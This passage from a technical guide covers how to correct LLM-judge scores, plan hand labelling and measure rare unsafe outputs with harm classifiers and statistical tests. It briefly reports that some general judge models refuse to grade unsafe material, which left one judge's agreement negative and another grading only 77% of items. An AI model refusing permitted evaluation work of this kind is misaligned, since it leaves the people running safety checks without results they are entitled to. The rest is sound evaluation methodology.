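Fine-tuning changes length and style, so it is likely to break that assumption. In the earlier case of polished bad answers, suppose both versions are truly at 60% and the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.55 on the new one. The judge now accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 72% of the new outputs:

| | Judge reports | Corrected with the old version's error rates | Corrected with its own error rates |
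|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| New version | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| Apparent gain | 6 points | 10 points | 0 points |

The raw scores show a false gain of six points, and reusing the old error rates increases it to ten. The correction divides every difference between reported rates by J, whether the difference comes from better answers or a more lenient judge. With a J of 0.3, the same six-point gain would become 20 points.

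Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case in real data. On MMLU-Pro's biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at evaluating both models but much worse with Gemma, where its J was 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The results for Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
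|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates turned a small lead for Gemma into a huge and apparently certain lead for Qwen. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal. Weighted PPI correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by ten points. The error was nearly the same with both judges, so the labelled questions may by chance have suited Gemma better than the rest did. With such weak judges, the weighted estimate relies mostly on the hand labels, so a chance skew in the labelled questions also skews the estimate.

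Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, both with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the same error rates shouldn't be used to correct both models' scores. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that they can be. On the mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, but the shared correction produced a clear lead when the models were nearly tied.

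The team would miss even the large drop in specificity described above about half the time. With about 80 bad outputs in each version's sample, the margin of error on the difference between the two specificities is almost ±15 points, and the true drop is 15 points. The team should label a fresh sample from each version and correct each score with that version's labels.

That costs another $60 per version, but it makes the comparison much safer. If the true shares are 50% and 60% and the judge's error rates are 0.9 and 0.7 for both versions, weighted PPI with 200 labels per version gives a margin of ±7.7 points on the gain, compared with ±9.7 for the hand labels alone. Labelling both versions' answers to the same prompts can narrow the margin further. For each prompt, the team then subtracts the old label from the new one and the old verdict from the new one, and applies the weighted formula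 to these differences.

Changing the judge takes less work than changing the model under test, because the hand labels remain valid. The team only has to run the new judge on the labelled outputs and the full set.

### How many outputs to label

A team can calculate how many labels it needs before paying for them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with n*, the number of labels that would give the desired margin without a judge. With N outputs in total, all scored by the judge, the number of labels needed is

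n = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 expert reviews without a judge. If a judge with a ρ² of 0.70 scores 2,000 outputs, 65 reviews are enough. Scoring more outputs helps less and less, because the number of reviews needed can't fall below 200 × (1 − ρ²), which is 60.

For the customer-service team, with 5,000 outputs and a true share near 60%, the formula gives:

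| Desired margin | Hand labels alone | With the running judge (ρ² = 0.385) | With a better judge (ρ² = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±6 points | 257 | 162 | 80 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 234 | 117 |
| ±4 points | 577 | 372 | 189 |
| ±3 points | 1,025 | 685 | 360 |

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, a ρ² of 0.70 means both are about 92%. Reaching that level would save the team more labels than any change of formula, so the team's time is usually better spent improving the judge's prompt or reference answers.

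The calculation requires a value for ρ² in advance, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. With 50 labels, the estimate for the judge in the running example could easily fall between 0.2 and 0.6. For a margin of ±5 points, the team would then plan for between 155 and 300 labels. The team should plan with a low value of ρ², or label in batches and recalculate after each batch, without stopping early just because the result looks good.

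Labelling more outputs where the judge is unreliable saves a little more. In Kim's example, a set of 1,000 outputs has a ρ² of 0.8 in one half and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 hand labels used alone takes 94 labels if the team draws 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. By the formula above, a uniform sample would need about 101. The saving reached 12.9% in Kim's most favourable case and was just over 2% when the two halves were more alike. Uneven sampling also requires weighting each group by its size in the full set when computing the final figure.

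Choi and colleagues tested a related method that needs no judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and labelled a random sample from each group. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error in the accuracy estimate was 2.46 points. A plain random sample of that size would give about 2.8 points at GPT-5.5's accuracy of 81%. Dividing the labels equally among the groups raised the error to 4.56 points, because it left too few labels for the large groups. The method can work even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as it separates better answers from worse ones.

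### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With very few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) proposes limiting these rates to a plausible range, then finding the combination of true share, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the observed labels and verdicts most probable.

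The range for each rate is the interval that contains it with 75% probability, calculated from the hand labels. For the customer-service team's sample, sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.86 and 0.92 and specificity between about 0.64 and 0.75. The intervals narrow as the team labels more examples.

On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as weighted PPI, which is roughly the gain from having 10% more labels. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

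Restricting the error rates to a range introduces some bias, because the true rates may lie outside it. Shen and colleagues also use the same labels to set the range and fit the estimate, which worked in their experiments but isn't covered by their mathematical analysis. Labels on an earlier version of the model could be used to set a narrower range. But if fine-tuning has changed the judge's error rates, that range could exclude the true values, and collecting more verdicts would not remove the resulting bias. With 200 labels on a new version, weighted PPI is the safer choice.

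## Measuring rare failures, such as unsafe answers

A judge that measures average quality well can still miscount unsafe answers. When failures are rare, a few false alarms per hundred safe answers can outnumber the real failures. Teams still need the count because fine-tuning can make a model less safe, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports.

### Why most flags are wrong when failures are rare

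Suppose 1% of the customer-service team's 5,000 outputs are unsafe, for instance because they tell a customer to keep using an overheating battery. The judge catches 95% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, which makes it far more accurate than the judge in the running example. On average, the verdicts look like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
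| Unsafe | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Safe | 99 | 4,851 | 4,950 |
| Total | 146.5 | 4,853.5 | 5,000 |

The judge flags 2.9% of outputs as unsafe, almost three times the true share. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 47.5 / 146.5, or 32%. It labels 98% of outputs correctly, but a program that labeled every output safe would be correct on 99%.

The same judge looks much better when failures are common:

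| Truly unsafe | Judge reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 98% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 92% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 71% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |

Researchers usually test safety judges on sets near the top of this table, so a good published score is weak evidence of how a judge will perform near the bottom. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a Claude judge caught 79 of the 83 responses that humans labeled unsafe and wrongly flagged 35 of the 772 they labeled safe. About 10% of the responses were unsafe, and the judge's precision was 69%. If only 1% had been unsafe, the same error rates would have given a precision of 17%.

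High agreement between judges also gives little assurance that a low failure rate has been measured accurately. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used three strong judges to check GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on a sample of 500 prompts, and they agreed with it 98.1% of the time on average. That is enough for comparing failure rates of 10% and 30%, but the 1.9% disagreement is larger than a failure rate of 1%.

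A change in style can look like a change in quality, as with the polished bad answers earlier. If the new version's style raised the false-flag rate from 2% to 3%, the share of answers the judge flags would rise from 2.9% to 3.9%, the same as if the unsafe share had doubled.

### Why 200 hand labels are too few

The Rogan–Gladen formula would correct 2.9% to 1% if the team knew the judge's error rates exactly. But an estimate of the false-flag rate from 200 safe outputs has a margin of error of ±1.9 points, which is larger than the 1% rate the team wants to measure. Reducing the margin to ±0.5 points would take about 3,000 safe outputs.

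Weighted PPI doesn't make up for the small sample. The squared correlation between this judge's verdicts and the truth is only 0.30, so 200 labels with weighted PPI give at most the precision of 286 labels without it, and the margin of error on the unsafe share is still more than one percentage point.

Labelling 200 random outputs without using the judge is no better. The sample would contain two unsafe outputs on average, and none 13% of the time. Even if none of the 200 were unsafe, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with failures in generated code, where labelling directly sampled outputs found no examples of most of the failures the paper studied.

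Rare failures are easier to measure with prompts that provoke them. The SORRY-Bench test has 440 unsafe requests on 44 topics, and the models tested on it complied with anywhere from under 10% to more than half of them. A team can run both versions of its model on such requests and use an ordinary judge to compare the results. This measures how the model responds to unsafe requests, but not how often an ordinary customer gets an unsafe answer.

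### Small harm classifiers against general judges

A harm classifier is a small model trained only to decide whether a text is harmful. An early standard was the HarmBench test's classifier, built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared it with other evaluators on answers that three experts had labelled. The labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B matched the experts' more than 90% of the time, compared with 87.7% for Llama Guard 2 and 78.3% for the HarmBench classifier.

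Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, collected 7,040 human labels on whether an answer complied with an unsafe request. They trained small models on 2,640 of them and tested on the other 4,400:

| Evaluator | Kappa with people | Time to judge 440 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.789 | 260 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.539 | 18 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the labels | 0.810 | 11 seconds |
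| BERT, a much smaller model, trained on the labels | 0.746 | 4 seconds |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.525 | 16 seconds |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.390 | 13 seconds |

The trained Mistral matched GPT-4o, but it had an advantage because its training data included labeled answers to all 440 test requests. The ready-made classifiers were at a disadvantage because they detect harm, which is not quite the same as compliance. So labels for the exact question matter more than a model's size or whether it is described as a safety tool.

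Some general models also refuse to judge unsafe material. When asked to reason first, Llama 3 8B refused so often that its kappa fell to −0.51, because Xie and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong verdict. Refusals still occur in *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test about national security and public safety. Claude Opus 4.5 and the older o4-mini agreed with people almost equally well (kappa 0.725 and 0.716), but Opus judged only 77% of the items, while o4-mini judged all of them. A team should count a refusal to judge as a flag, because the judge is most likely to refuse on the unsafe outputs the team is trying to find.

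Newer general judges are not reliably better at this task. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured agreement with people on 200 responses and found 93.0% for GPT-4o-mini, 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Small classifiers have improved a good deal. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, compare them on six sets of labelled answers by F1, a score that combines precision and catch rate:

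F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, averages 70.5 out of 100. Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 81.3 with 0.6 billion parameters and 83.6 with 4 billion, and HaloGuard also scores 83.6 with 0.8 billion. HaloGuard's developers chose its thresholds on the same test sets, but it still scored 83.3 on held-out halves. Llama Guard scores low largely because it misses harmful responses. *RealGuard* (2026) found that versions 3 and 4 caught only about 53% of them.

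These F1 scores come from sets in which 17% to 57% of the answers are unsafe. On one of them, WildGuardTest, HaloGuard caught 69.9% of the unsafe answers and flagged 4.9% of the safe ones, for a precision of 74%. If 1% of the team's outputs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, HaloGuard would flag 5.5% of the outputs, and only 13% of those flags would be right. But the error rates vary between sets. HaloGuard's false-flag rate was zero on HarmBench and 27% on Aegis 2.0, so the team has to measure it on its own outputs.

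A harm classifier can also score well without using the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard on 332 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. It flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs and flagged both or neither in the rest, which suggests that its labels depended on the prompt. Such a classifier would give the old and new versions of a model nearly the same score whatever they answered. Further training on matched answers reduced the problem. A team can run the same test with a few dozen pairs.

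### When the outputs are unusual

The weakest results come from answers that researchers deliberately provoked. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 answers that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. They counted an answer as harmful even if it only partly complied. The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts are clear.

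Four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers. This understates their accuracy in everyday use, because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the sample as harmful. But it shows that a second classifier may fail to correct the first one's false flags.

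The problem grows when a test samples many answers to each prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if the judge flags any of them. With a false-flag rate of 2% and independent errors, a set of 100 safe answers would get at least one flag 87% of the time.

Ordinary changes in output style can also make a safety judge miss more unsafe answers. *Know Thy Judge* found that style alone could raise the miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. If the miss rate rose from 5% to 29% after fine-tuning, the new version could look safer even if it were not. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were also less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm.

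### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

MagicSchool sells AI tools that millions of teachers use. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model did not confirm 94% of them. When a vendor upgraded a judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse.

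The company had 21 evaluators in the study, each a judge prompt for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or cutting off an answer. It made three changes. Many evaluators now run the same judge up to five times and flag an answer only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most answers need little more than one run. The company also chose a judge model for each evaluator, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and teaching and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure. It also made many of the rubrics more lenient. For example, the flattery rubric used to fail any answer with three phrases of strong praise, but now fails an answer only if praise unmistakably dominates it.

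On 2,482 invented edge cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, raising precision from 0.6% to 49%. Most of the improvement probably came from the new rubrics. Running the judge three times with the old rubrics cut flags by only about 40% on the three evaluators where the company tried it. With a new rubric and a single run, the reading-level evaluator went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

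The 0.6% may be too low because fixed rules dismissed many of the 4,002 early flags, whereas people read all 88 of the later ones. The company also tuned its evaluators on the same cases it used to measure them, so the improvement could be smaller on new cases.

The revised evaluators caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures. These cases were synthetic and deliberately obvious, and several judge models had to agree on each before it entered the set, so the result doesn't show how well the evaluators catch subtle failures in real use. Some evaluators were also tested on only a few cases. An evaluator that caught 12 out of 12 could still have a true capture rate as low as 73.5%.

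Requiring unanimity can only lower the catch rate. If three runs of the 95% judge erred independently, all three would flag 86% of unsafe outputs and almost no safe ones. Ahmed and colleagues instead recommend treating an output as suspect if even a small minority of judges flags it. If one flag from three independent judges were enough, the team would catch nearly every unsafe output and wrongly flag 5.9% of safe ones. Real judges share many errors, so both effects would be smaller. Unanimity suited MagicSchool because its flags go to analysts who decide what to fix, and a separate system handles urgent cases. The minority rule is safer for catching dangerous advice to customers.

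Five broader evaluators, which checked whether answers followed their instructions, never became usable. Even the best settings flagged 2% to 21% of cases. Rohlfs and colleagues now favor a separate evaluator for each important instruction, which is good advice for a company with many policies.

### Certifying that failures are below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs good evidence that the failure rate is below a limit, not the exact rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a hypothesis test for this that uses an imperfect judge. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit α, and certifies the model only if the judge flags too few outputs for that assumption to be plausible.

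People first label a small holdout of outputs, and the judge scores the same ones. This gives estimates of the catch rate c and the false-flag rate f. A model exactly at the limit should then have a flag rate of

a = f + (c − f) × α

The judge scores a much larger set of n outputs, and the model passes if the share flagged is below

a − 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/n + α² × c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/m₀]

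where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs in the holdout. The last two terms make the test stricter when there are few labels. The factor 1.645 holds the chance of certifying a model at the limit to about 5%.

Suppose the limit is 10% and the holdout has 20 unsafe and 400 safe outputs. If the judge has a catch rate of 95% and a false-flag rate of 2%, a is 11.3%, and the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 9.8% of 5,000 outputs. If the model's true failure rate is 5%, the judge flags about 6.7% of outputs, so the model passes.

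The method doesn't work with a limit of 1%. Even if the holdout had 50 unsafe and 200 safe outputs, the judge would have to flag fewer than 1.3% of the 5,000 outputs for a model to pass. The judge mistakenly flags 2% of safe outputs, so even a perfectly safe model would fail.

Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their test detects a good model more often than hand labels alone only if

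(c − f)² > [α² × c(1 − c)/R + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

where R is the model's true failure rate. For this judge the left side is 0.86. The right side is 0.55 for a limit of 10% and a true rate of 5%, so the judge helps. For a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5% it is about 4.1, so the judge makes the test worse. The false-flag rate would have to be below about 0.35% to change that.

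In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the test kept false certifications near 5%, but PPI methods usually certified good models more often. The test's main advantage is that it shows how accurate a judge has to be. Feng and colleagues warn that its approximations may be less precise when failures are rare, and that a team should choose its judge using labels that are not in the holdout.

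Hand labels alone are enough to check that a model's failure rate is below 1%. If people read 299 random outputs and find no failures, the team can be 95% confident that it is. The labels cost $90 at the crowdworker rate used earlier. However, a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass this test only 55% of the time.

### Screen, read the flags, then sample the rest

For rare failures, the evaluator is more useful for finding outputs to read than for estimating the failure rate. The team should run it on all 5,000 outputs and have people read every output it flags. With the 95% judge, people would read about 147 outputs, at a cost of about $44, and find about 48 real failures. They would find one or two by reading 147 random outputs. If the evaluator gives a probability, as many harm classifiers do, the team can lower the threshold until it flags as many outputs as people can read.

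The confirmed failures show that at least 0.95% of outputs are unsafe. To estimate how many the judge missed, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs. If they read 300 and find no failures, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged outputs are unsafe, which puts the total between 0.95% and 1.9%. Reading 1,000 without finding a failure would lower the upper limit to about 1.2%. A single failure among 300 would suggest that the judge had missed about 16 unsafe outputs in total.

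Skipping the sample of responses the judge labeled safe is risky, even though nearly all of them will be safe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, people read 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had labeled unsafe and 100 it had labeled safe, and found one error in the first group and 13 in the second. The paper describes the resulting underestimate as mild, but if the judge had flagged 10% of all responses and these samples were typical, the true unsafe share would be about 22%.

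As with any hand labelling, readers should get the flagged and unflagged outputs in one shuffled set, without the judge's verdicts. The team can keep the confirmed failures to test its next evaluator, but it should record which ones came from the unflagged sample. On a set built only from flagged outputs, the old judge would appear to catch every failure, and any new judge would look worse.
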